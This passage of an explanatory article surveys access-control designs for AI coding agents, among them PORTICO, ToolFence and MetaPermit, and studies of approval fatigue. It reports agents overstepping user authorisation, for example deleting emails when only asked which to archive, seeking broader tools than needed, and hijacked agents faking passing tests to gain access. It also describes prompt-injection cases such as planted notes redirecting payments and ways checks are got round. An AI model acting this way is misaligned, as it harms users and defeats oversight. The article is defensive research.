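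A restart loses the agents' unfinished work, and the addition to the manifest lasts for the whole new session, even if the agent needs the file for only two minutes. It may last longer, because the next person to use the manifest has little reason to delete a line that causes no errors. A restart is reasonable for a 20-minute job like writing these tests, but much less so for an agent that has been working all day.

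### Lingering Authority: additions agreed in advance

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes a system called PORTICO that opens extra access during a task and closes it again when the reason for it ends. Someone writes a contract before the task starts. A simplified contract for the test writer might be:

```yaml
initial_allowed_resources:
  - {path: "/work/shop", access: read}
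  - {path: "/work/shop/tests", access: read_write}
escalation_paths:
  - id: order-schema
    trigger: authority request
    allowed_resources:
      - {path: "/work/common/schema.json", access: read}
    phases: [inspect, patch, test]
    until: [tests_pass, subgoal_complete, phase_exit]
forbidden_resources:
  - {path: "/work/billing/api.yaml", access: read}
```

The test writer starts without access to the schema file but can ask for it. PORTICO's algorithm has three parts:

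- **Before the task**, a compiler turns the contract into a set of starting permissions, rules for additions, conditions for closing them, and prohibitions that always apply.
- **At each request**, PORTICO closes any grant whose end condition has been met and checks the prohibitions. If the agent wants to use a tool, it needs a starting permission or a live grant. If the agent is asking for more access, PORTICO looks for a matching rule and refuses if there is none.
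- **After each tool call**, PORTICO records events from sources it trusts, such as the result of a test that it launched itself. It discards any claim by the model that the tests passed or that a person approved something.

A successful request creates a handle without opening the file. The handle is a reference that works only for that file, operation and grant, and the agent can use it from its next step. When the grant closes, the handle disappears from the agent's list of options. If the agent tries to use it anyway, PORTICO blocks the call before the tool runs. Reopening the grant requires a new trusted event, such as a new phase of the task or a person's approval.

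Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B on three sets of artificial coding tasks. Suite A includes tempting files and actions outside the agent's task. Suite B has ordinary work that often needs extra files partway through. Suite C surrounds ordinary work with hostile or misleading material. Each task ran five times.

| | Full access | Fixed list of permissions | PORTICO, no additions | PORTICO, with additions |
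|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A: runs with a forbidden action | 100% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Suite B: tasks completed | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Suite C: tasks completed | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Suite C: runs that stayed within the contract | 69% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The rise from 21% to 87% in Suite B is the best evidence here that agents need some way to widen their access. The zeros are less informative because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as forbidden.

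Santos-Grueiro measured what closing a grant adds by comparing PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused every time and the other version always allowed it. In six further cases with a live model, covering changes to files and Git repositories and network connections, PORTICO blocked every action attempted after the access was no longer needed, and the other version blocked none. These results follow almost directly from the design, but they confirm that the design works on actions with consequences as well as on reads.

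Closing grants can prevent an agent from finishing its task. PORTICO completed all 14 tasks in the main test on real Python projects, including Flask and Requests, but it completed 31 of 42 runs in a supplementary set, where the version that never closed grants completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or gave the agent no way to reopen it, and some models didn't ask again.

PORTICO's main limitation in the running example is that the contract's author has to foresee the request. If the author hadn't thought of schema.json, the agent couldn't have got it. PORTICO therefore suits access that the author expects an agent might need, and unforeseen access requires another route. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

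### Elastic least privilege: access with a price

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes charging an agent for any access above a small baseline. The owner sets an envelope, which is the most access the agent may receive without a change of policy. Access between the baseline and the envelope comes as a lease, which a program called the issuer ends on time.

The price depends on how powerful the access is and on what else the session has touched. In the paper's illustration, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. A read lease can last up to 60 minutes and a write lease up to 20. The proposal also has a ceiling on combinations. No session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. If a session already has a share *φ* of those three properties, the issuer multiplies its prices by

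*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*).

Suppose the test writer has read a stranger's bug report, so its session has one of the three properties and *s* is 1.5. Leasing the schema file costs 1.5 units a minute. If it then leases the billing file, which somebody has labelled sensitive, *s* rises to 3 and each file costs 3 units a minute, double the schema file's earlier price. With all three properties the price would be infinite, so the issuer refuses the lease. The properties stay with the session after a lease ends because the agent still has the text in its context.

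Each lease uses part of a budget that refills over time. Repeated requests increase the amount that new leases use, and when the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all access above the baseline. If a request is within the envelope but exceeds the remaining budget, the owner decides whether to grant it. If the same lease recurs across tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline, which the owner must also approve.

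The agent's model is given these prices, so it could choose a read-only tool over one that can write, or give up a lease early to save budget. In the paper's example, an agent repairing a build reads the code first, requests write access six minutes later and returns both leases when it finishes. This costs 93 units, compared with 240 for leasing both for 20 minutes from the start.

This design is a proposal that nobody has tested in full. The example comes from a short simulation. The designers chose its settings to make the behaviour visible, and they warn against treating it as an empirical result. Some parts of the design already exist, such as GitHub tokens that expire after an hour and work only in named repositories. The limits on total access follow logically if every route to a resource goes through the issuer, the labels are right and credentials expire on time. It is unclear whether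 a model would respond sensibly to prices. It might ignore them, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished.

### Earned authority: more access on evidence

In *Lingering Authority*, the contract's author decides which request opens which file. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, consider agents that change as they work, and let the grant grow when specified evidence appears. The user sets a ceiling *B*, a smaller starting grant and a list of changes that the grant can survive. Whatever grant the runtime proposes at time *t*, the agent receives only the part within the ceiling:

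*P*(*t*) = *P*(proposed, *t*) ∩ *B*.

The runtime can narrow the grant at any time, but it can widen the grant only if the evidence condition is met. Only the user can replace *B*. If the agent acquires a new tool, starts a sub-agent or moves from testing to deployment, and the list of changes doesn't include this, the runtime suspends the grant. It does so even if the next action would be within the ceiling, because the user approved a different agent or a different stage of work.

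An operator could apply this to the running example by opening /work/common once the first tests pass. But the test writer could make its own tests pass by having them check nothing. Zhang and Zhang accept this limitation. Evidence that an agent can produce itself may reduce its access in ordinary runs, but a hijacked agent could produce the same evidence and reach everything in *B*. For a tighter limit on access, at least one piece of evidence has to come from outside the session, for example from an independent evaluator or a new user approval.

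The paper proves that an agent's effects stay within the ceilings that users issued, provided that a request never understates what the action will do. A request to run pytest doesn't meet that condition unless something else restricts what the tests can do.

A failed attempt can also be evidence that a task needs more access. *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) describes an agent that works out which part of its setup caused a failure, such as its model, tools or permissions, and expands only that part. On the AB-ConfigBench benchmark, every part it identified was deficient, but it missed some other deficient parts. The agent can turn a predicted need for permission into a request but can't approve it. After a success, it also tried removing one thing at a time, and the task still passed its check in 56% of those trials, so a successful run is poor evidence that the agent needed everything it had.

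### ToolFence: a second model reviews the request

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, have a model draft the permissions from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Each permission names a tool and where its sensitive arguments must come from. If the user asks an agent to pay a bill, for instance, the recipient has to come from the bill that the user named. When the agent proposes a call that no permission covers, the following happens:

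1. A conventional program refuses the call and records it as a pending proposal.
2. A separate model reviews the proposal. In the published prompt, it receives the user's request, the tool's trusted description and the required source of each argument. It doesn't receive the web pages or emails the agent has read.
3. If the reviewer approves, the program adds a permission for this task.
4. The agent proposes the call again, and the program checks the actual arguments before it runs the tool.

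The prompt also leaves out the argument values, so an attacker can't hide a message to the reviewer in a file name. The reviewer approves only the type of call, and the check in step 4 is what stops a payment to the wrong account.

Li and colleagues tested these reviews on Agent Security Bench with the model Llama 3.3 70B. The reviews raised the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 35.8% to 44.3%, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose only slightly, from 4.8% to 5.1%. They used an average of 0.9 model calls per task.

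They also tested how narrow an approved permission should be. When a permission specified only the tool, the program accepted about 89% of unauthorised proposals. When it also specified the source of the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses, the program accepted under 2% and still allowed every legitimate proposal. The researchers deliberately included repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage in the test, so the size of the drop partly reflects their choice of cases. ToolFence exempts reads from the limit on uses, so approval to read the schema file would last until the task ended.

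### Agent libOS: approval is only one of the conditions

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime in which an agent can gain new skills and tools without gaining access to anything that already exists. An action has to meet all of these conditions:

allowed = live process ∧ capability ∧ within task ceiling ∧ policy or human approval ∧ within budget ∧ valid operation.

The task ceiling applies to the whole task, including every sub-agent. An agent can take an action only if it holds a capability for that action and the ceiling allows it, so an agent with a broad capability from earlier work can't use it for something the current task excludes.

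The same rule applies to human approval. If the test writer asks to read the billing file and the developer clicks "approve", Agent libOS still refuses, because the test writer has no capability for that file. Approval works only for actions that the agent's capabilities and ceiling already cover but that need confirmation. A one-time approval creates a single-use lease. Before the action runs, the runtime checks again that the agent, resource and arguments match what the person saw.

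For the task to open the billing file, the operator's own program has to issue a new capability. If the operator set an explicit ceiling that excludes the file, the ceiling has to change too. If the operator set no ceiling, the runtime uses the starting capabilities to limit what the model may request, but the operator's program can still grant more later. This is convenient for late requests, but an operator who wants a firm ceiling has to write one. Within a ceiling, an empty list of permitted outside effects allows none, whereas leaving the list out adds no restriction.

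In Zhang's tests, all 33 scripted tasks succeeded safely, with no unauthorised effects or wrongful denials. Another 12 workflow runs with a real model succeeded safely. The scripted tasks follow fixed plans, so they test whether the runtime applies its rules, not whether people issue sensible capabilities during a task.

### Who may approve an addition?

| Design | Who decides | What counts as a reason | How narrow the addition is | When it ends |
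|---|---|---|---|---|
| New manifest | The operator | The operator's judgment | Whatever the operator writes | With the new session, or later |
| PORTICO | The contract's author, in advance | A request that matches a rule | Listed files and operations | At a trusted event, such as a passed test |
| Elastic least privilege | The issuer within the envelope, the owner when the budget is too small | Enough budget and a permitted combination | One kind of operation on one resource | When the lease or budget runs out, or the agent returns it |
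| Earned authority | The runtime within the user's ceiling | Evidence that the user specified | Any part of the ceiling | When the runtime narrows or suspends the grant |
| ToolFence | A separate model | Fit with the user's request | One tool, with fixed sources for its arguments | When its uses run out or the task ends |
| Agent libOS | The operator's program, plus a person for some actions | Every condition holds | As little as one exact action | After one use, or at expiry |

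Only ToolFence lets a model approve access that nobody listed in advance. It is therefore the most useful of these designs for unforeseen needs, but it also depends most on a model's judgment. PORTICO, elastic least privilege and earned authority automate decisions only within limits that somebody has already accepted. They could share the schema file without interrupting anyone, but sharing a billing file outside those limits would still require its owner's approval.

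### When untrusted text suggested the request

Suppose the test writer reads a stranger's bug report that says orders fail because of a field defined in /work/billing/api.yaml. The agent's request to read that file looks the same whether the stranger is trying to help or wants the agent to copy parts of the file into a public test.

Agents discover most of what they need by reading something, such as an error message or a line of code that mentions another file, so refusing every request that came from a document would block too many legitimate ones. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a login code and tells the user to enter it. An agent that ignored those instructions couldn't log in.

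A restart gives the operator time to read the bug report. But the report is still there, so the new agent may read it too, with access to the billing file from the start.

PORTICO would refuse the billing file whatever the report contained, because text in a report can't add a rule to the contract. If the report had mentioned schema.json instead, PORTICO would grant the request, since the contract makes that file available on request. The attacker would gain only a read that the contract's author had already accepted. A hijacked test writer might keep that access open by keeping a test failing, so it would be sensible to add a fixed time limit to the contract.

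The simulation in the elastic least privilege paper includes a very similar attack. An agent summarising public issues reads an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It requests one private repository a minute, and the issuer grants eight. When the agent tries to publish the code, the issuer refuses because the session has already combined untrusted input with sensitive data. A ninth repository would use too much of the budget, so the owner receives a single request, which grows to cover 22 repositories. That is unusual for an agent meant to summarise issues. Soon afterwards the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

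The issuer let the agent read the code but prevented it from publishing, without judging whether it needed the code. This is good protection if the labels are right and publication is the main danger. But it can also block honest work, because an agent that has read public bug reports and private code can't publish its repair unless the owner grants an exception or another session receives a cleaned-up handover.

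Under earned authority, the report shouldn't count as evidence, because anyone could have written it. But if the operator accepts passing tests as evidence, the attacker can tell the agent to produce them. The billing file is then safe only if the user left it out of the ceiling.

ToolFence's reviewer never sees the bug report, so instructions in the report can't reach it. But the published prompt gives grounds for both refusing and approving this read. The reviewer must refuse a sensitive argument unless the value comes from the user or from a source the user named, and the path came from a stranger. The reviewer must also approve reads unless they plainly serve a different goal, and reading an interface description to write tests looks like part of the job. The decision may depend on whether ToolFence has classified file paths as sensitive.

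ToolFence's results on AgentLAB, a set of attacks that unfold over many steps, suggest that this is a real weakness. The attacks spread instructions over several records until the harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task. ToolFence reduced their success rate from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max and from 82.1% to 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to reviews that approved overly broad permissions.

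In Agent libOS, the report could lead the test writer to ask for access, and might even lead a hurried developer to approve the request, but the missing capability would still block the read. If the operator then issued the capability, the file's contents would keep their sensitivity label. Sending them anywhere outside, including to the company that runs the agent's language model, would need separate clearance.

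In the running example, the test writer's reason for requesting the schema file may repeat the attacker's words, and the main agent's model may accept them. The damage is limited because the main agent can share only what it already holds. The billing team has no such limit, so it needs better information. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends building the explanation for an owner from facts that the issuer holds, because an attacker may control the agent's own explanation. For the billing file, the runtime could search its log for the first appearance of the path and tell the team that it came from a stranger's bug report. The team could then answer the question behind the request, such as whether order totals are in cents, without giving either agent access to the file.

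## What goes wrong when access has to widen?

Adding access during a task requires somebody to predict what the task might need, or a person to read each request as it arrives. The agent also has to ask for no more than it needs. Even a reasonable addition can combine with permissions the agents already hold and produce a result that the resource's owner would have refused.

### How well can software predict a task's permissions?

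Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a program can work out an agent's permissions from a description of its task. The dataset has 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. A language model labelled each task with the fewest permissions it needs, chosen from 15 such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Independent experts who relabelled tasks agreed almost completely with the model's labels.

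Noyan's system grants a permission only if the department's fixed ceiling includes it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with the other permissions. The classifier scores each permission for a given task. Noyan tried both a small language model, RoBERTa-large, trained on 500 of the tasks, and a much larger one, Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples in its prompt.

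On the remaining 100 tasks, RoBERTa omitted at least one necessary permission in 21% and added at least one unnecessary permission in 23%. Claude Haiku omitted necessary permissions in fewer tasks (11%) but added unnecessary ones in more (42%). Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable classifier should omit a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. No setting of either classifier met both conditions.

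An operator who is tired of refusals can lower the score a permission needs to be granted, which gives the agent extra permissions in advance. In the table, "excess" is the average weight of unnecessary permissions per task, where weights range from 1 for the least risky permissions to 3 for the riskiest.

| Classifier | Setting | Tasks with every permission they needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
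| RoBERTa | Strictest | 73% | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa | Loosest | 84% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku | Strictest | 78% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku | Middle | 89% | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku | Loosest | 90% | 2.88 |

Padding helped at first, but more of it added little. Moving Claude Haiku from the middle setting to the loosest gave one more task in a hundred everything it needed, but more than doubled the unneeded access. It would be better to let the agent request access when it gets stuck on that one task.

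Even an imperfect prediction narrows a grant a lot. Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, the department ceilings removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted total, and adding RoBERTa raised that to 84.4%. But these figures include necessary permissions that the system removed by mistake, and with both in place, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

The running example would be harder to predict. A request to repair a failing test doesn't mention a billing file, so a classifier that sees only the request has no basis for predicting that the test writer will need one. Noyan's permissions are also much coarser than a list of paths. Reading a database is a single permission, whatever the data, and it accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa's unnecessary grants. Noyan recommends splitting it by how sensitive the data is. Each mistake would then be less harmful, but the classifier would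 have more distinctions to get wrong.

### What fixed prohibitions cost

One of Noyan's rules removes an agent's right to make web requests if the agent can also read uploaded files, because an agent with both permissions could send out a confidential file. The rules had no effect while the RoBERTa classifier chose the permissions, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it, so each agent held every permission within its department's ceiling.

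| Department | Risk-weighted permissions removed by the rules | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |
| The other three | 0% | 0 of 270 |

All 28 blocked tasks in Data and Analytics needed web requests but no uploaded files. They failed because the department's ceiling included both rights, and the rule forbade an agent from holding both even if it used only one. Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would not have used both rights.

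Noyan therefore suggests enforcing such rules while the agent works. An agent could start with both rights and would lose one only after using the other. This should spare nearly all of the 57 tasks, although Noyan didn't test it. PORTICO's experiments also suggest that access should be adjusted during the work, since late additions restored most of what had been lost. The best way to handle failed predictions is probably to start with narrow access and make it easy to request more.

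### Should a model or fixed rules judge each call?

A system can rely less on predicting what access an agent will need if it judges each tool call when the agent proposes it. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, and the agent reads a transaction note in which an attacker, Eve, pretends to be Alice and requests $1,500 for Eve. A rule about the payment tool can't separate the two transfers unless somebody lists every legitimate recipient. A model can compare each transfer with Alice's request, but Eve's note might lead it to approve the transfer to Eve.

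*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a smaller role. For each tool call, the model answers five multiple-choice questions, including whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the user's request justifies the arguments. Fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. The rules block the transfer to Eve because Alice's request doesn't justify that recipient. The refusal includes the reason, so the agent can try again with Bob's account.

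Ma and colleagues compared MetaPermit with asking the same model to allow or deny calls directly. With Qwen3-235B, agents under attack completed 29.3% of their tasks under MetaPermit and 12.8% when the model decided directly. With MiniMax-M2.7, the figures were closer, at 45.7% and 42.0%. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded in any of these tests.

MetaPermit was also more consistent than direct verdicts, but neither method was very consistent. When the researchers submitted each of 50 decisions 20 times, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 42% of them, compared with 32% for direct verdicts. The paper's claim of "31% more consistent" decisions is the relative increase from 32% to 42%.

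Inconsistent verdicts are a particular problem for late requests, because an agent can ask again after a refusal. If a check wrongly approves a request 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts succeed with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A runtime should therefore remember a refusal and reconsider it only when something relevant has changed.

MetaPermit hurt performance most on open-ended tasks, where an agent discovers part of what it has to do along the way. On GitHub tasks under attack, agents using Qwen3-235B completed 69% without a defence and 19% with MetaPermit. With MiniMax-M2.7, completion fell from 54% to 30%. Agents completed even fewer of these tasks with the two rival defences in the study, and with one of them they completed none, whichever model they used.

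This is probably because useful information in such tasks often comes from somebody other than the user. For example, the developer's request to repair a test does not mention /work/billing/api.yaml, so MetaPermit might refuse the read even if reading the file is sensible. The refusal is acceptable if it leads to a request that the billing team can answer. If it ends the attempt, the fixed rules have the same weakness as a prediction made before the task.

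### When approval becomes routine

Requests that software can't settle go to a person, who may not read them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet or connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords, keys or other sensitive files.

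These habits are self-reported. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey service and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening, so the sample doesn't represent all developers. Approving an internet search without much thought may also be reasonable.

Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Close code review doesn't make up for this, because an action can do harm that leaves no trace in the code. If the test writer reads the billing file but copies nothing from it, a review of the new tests won't show that it read the file.

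Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved requests without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve quickly may have had more incidents to learn from, so the difference doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to review fewer of the requests that still needed approval.

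Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those requests are probably safe, so deliberately dangerous ones are a better test of attention. A blog post by Hyrax reports that testers in Anthropic's experiment caught a dangerous command 143 of the 1,053 times they faced one, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

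Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why testers missed most of the commands at the start. They may not have understood what the commands would do, or may have taken less care than they would with their own files. Either way, approval gives little protection if the person giving it can't recognise a dangerous command.

People seem to read some requests more closely than others. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before it starts work. A rejected plan may only need revision, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 3% of prompts that users refuse. Still, a plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge, which a long shell command often doesn't.

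Anthropic responded by making "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, the default on several plans. In the same experiment, according to Hyrax, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic developed the classifier and reported the test, so an independent repetition would be useful. The classifier is a much better reviewer than a tired user, but even if the result holds up, 11% of dangerous commands were not blocked, so it can't replace a limit on what a command can reach.

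Manifests can help by making prompts rare. In the running example, only the request for the billing file has to reach a person. The prompt can show exactly what would change, in the way that programmers review edits to code:

```diff
  read:    /work/shop/**
+ read:    /work/billing/api.yaml   (until 17:30)
```

Some evidence from the survey supports this format. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a comparison gives people something concrete to check, though they didn't test approval prompts in this format.

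Reducing permission prompts takes more configuration in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability has to be configured. Operators who find this too much work may turn the restrictions off, so the default manifest for common tasks has to be usable with little editing.

### Agents that reach for more than they need

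An agent can ask for too much access even if nobody is attacking it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 544 scenarios, and more than half of the models often chose tools with more access than the task required. Each scenario offers three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six can do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can search the whole workspace.

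The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. An agent could then retry, use another narrow tool or switch to a broad one. Agents used a broad tool too early in between under 10% of scenarios (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet) and 64.9% (the much smaller Qwen3-8B).

Failures made agents more likely to choose broad tools. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A refusal from an enforcement point also looks like a failed call. The study didn't test refusals, but an agent that can't read one billing file might ask for the whole billing directory or try the command shell, which is another reason to word refusals clearly.

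The researchers tried three ways to change this behaviour. Training a model to refuse harmful requests worked well for that purpose but had little reliable effect on this behaviour. System prompt instructions to prefer narrow tools reduced the problem, but less so once narrow tools had failed. Training aimed at privileges worked best. It first used examples that compared the tools' access, then rewarded models for finishing the task with narrow tools and penalised them for using broad ones too soon.

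| Training | Model | Too much access before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Ministral-8B | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Preferring narrow tools | Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 27.0% |

The training on privileges did little harm to general ability. The three trained models kept at least 95.8% of their original scores on three general tests. But even after training, Qwen3-8B sought more access than it needed in more than a quarter of scenarios. Training is a good way to reduce unnecessary requests, but the manifest has to stop the rest by leaving out broad tools, so that the agent can't choose them.

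### Acting beyond the user's request

Newer and larger models also exceed what users authorise. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from 44 documented cases of agents doing this. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which emails could be archived or deleted, and the agent deletes some. The researchers built 286 tasks and ran them with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total.

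The agents did something outside the user's authorisation in 19.2% of runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Among runs where the agent completed the task, 19.1% also included an unauthorised action.

Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of similar tasks to find out what leads agents to exceed their authority. In one version, malicious text told the agent to exceed its authority or misled it about what it could do. In the other, the agent faced ordinary pressure, of the kind a file, an old memory or another person's message might create.

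| Model | Malicious text | Ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |

All four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, though the difference for GLM 5.3 was not statistically significant. A defence that only detects prompt injection would therefore miss much of the problem. A manifest applies in both cases, because read-only access to the mailbox prevents deletions whatever their cause.

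The researchers based the tasks on known failures and left the forbidden actions technically possible, in order to measure the agents' own restraint. The 19.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday work. But the researchers counted only actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its judgments about authorisation. Outside benchmarks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their own agents exceeded their authorised scope.

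Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for model, program, effort and type of task. Asking may not be the cause, since an agent that recognises a doubtful case may be more careful in other ways. The simulated user refused every proposal outside its authorisation. A person who approves 97% of prompts would refuse far fewer, and encouraging agents to ask more often could make approval even more routine.

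### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden result

A new permission can do harm in combination with others even if the request is narrow, the agent is honest and the owner reads the prompt carefully. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions rather than any single one. The same thing can happen without an attacker when each access is within some agent's grant but the accesses together produce a result that the manifests were meant to prevent.

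In the running example, the billing team allows the test writer, but not the main agent, to read /work/billing/api.yaml until 17:30. The following steps are then possible:

| Time | Action | Why the enforcement point allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 17:10 | The test writer reads /work/billing/api.yaml | The temporary grant lists the file |
| 17:15 | The test writer saves parts of it as sample data in /work/shop/tests/orders.json | It may write in /work/shop/tests |
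| 17:30 | The runtime withdraws the temporary grant | |
| 17:35 | The main agent reads /work/shop/tests/orders.json | It may read everything in /work/shop |

The main agent now has billing data that its own manifest doesn't allow it to fetch, and it still has the copy after the temporary grant ends. If the developer later publishes the shop's code, the sample data will be published too. Copying a few realistic values into a test is ordinary practice, so the test writer might do this without any bad instruction.

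A runtime can look for this problem before anyone approves the request. Write *f* → *g* if some agent may read *f* and write *g*. An agent can then obtain the contents of *f* if it may read *f* itself, or if there is a chain

*f* → … → *g*

that ends at a file the agent may read. The proposed grant adds an arrow from /work/billing/api.yaml to /work/shop/tests. Since the main agent can read the tests, the runtime can warn the billing team that approval for one agent may in effect be approval for both. The team could then offer a copy without the internal addresses, or require a person to check the new tests before the main agent can read them.

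This check reports only what could happen. In a project where several agents share directories, it may produce so many warnings that people ignore them. Refusing every grant it flags would block legitimate work, as Noyan's fixed prohibitions did. The check also misses anything that travels in a prompt or over the network unless the runtime includes those channels in the diagram.

The runtime can instead track what the agents actually do. Once the test writer has read the billing file, the runtime can label everything that agent writes afterwards as billing data and keep those files from the main agent. This avoids refusing a grant that would never lead to a copy. But the runtime can't easily determine which later files contain billing data, so it has to label harmless tests as well, which could keep the main agent from using the tests it asked for.

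Listing bad combinations of permissions by hand probably won't be enough. Noyan's 15 permissions form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, and a manifest with paths and hosts has far more. A rule about broad classes, such as the limit on combinations in the elastic least privilege proposal, is easier to maintain.

### Does the halting problem rule out a complete check?

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, argues that no check on an agent's permissions can be complete, even one that considers the context of each action. The argument relies on the proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop (the halting problem).

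Their proof imagines a perfect checker that can examine any agent in advance and tell whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. It then goes as follows:

1. Take any program *M* and any input *w*.
2. Instruct an agent to ignore all outside instructions, simulate *M* on *w*, and delete the root directory if and only if *M* stops.
3. Give this agent to the checker. If the checker answers "unsafe", *M* must stop on *w*. If it answers "safe", *M* must run forever.
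4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

Shi and colleagues extend the argument to context-aware checks. Listing the files in a directory looks harmless but may be a step towards deleting them, so fully judging one action would require predicting everything that follows. They also cite Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. In their view, whether an input makes an agent depart from its intended behaviour is such a property.

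An enforcement point doesn't have to predict what an agent will do, so it can work even though the proof limits what anyone can predict about arbitrary agents. Suppose the agent from the proof runs under a manifest that doesn't permit it to delete the root directory. If *M* stops, the agent tries to delete the directory and the enforcement point refuses. Otherwise, the agent never tries. The directory is safe in both cases, so nobody has to know whether *M* stops.

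Practical agents also run under limits, such as the test writer's 20 minutes. A computer can find out whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps by running it for that many steps, so the halting problem is not the practical obstacle to predicting an agent's behavior. Prediction would still take far too much computation, because the model can produce different text each time and the files and web pages it will read are unknown.

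The argument rules out a check that gives the right answer in every case, but not one that refuses every dangerous case along with some harmless ones. The diagram of arrows is a check of this kind. For a fixed list of agents and locations, a simple search always finishes and finds every chain of permitted reads and writes, but some of the warnings it produces are false.

The survey's concern is stronger when a check is supposed to recognise intent. In its example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. A manifest that lists only "read email" allows both. Even a checker with unlimited computing power would have trouble separating acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, because the user never specified exactly which uses were acceptable. Granting access to a narrower resource, such as one folder of meeting notes, would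 help more than a better prediction.

Shi and colleagues propose comparing the agent's current trustworthiness with the risk of each action:

trust in what the agent has read × trust in its plan ÷ risk of the action.

The system allows the action if the ratio is high, refuses it if the ratio is low, and leaves the cases in between to a person. This could be a sensible way to choose which requests need attention, but the trust scores are also estimates that depend on context, so the survey's objection applies to them too. The doubtful cases would also go to the kind of reviewers who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.
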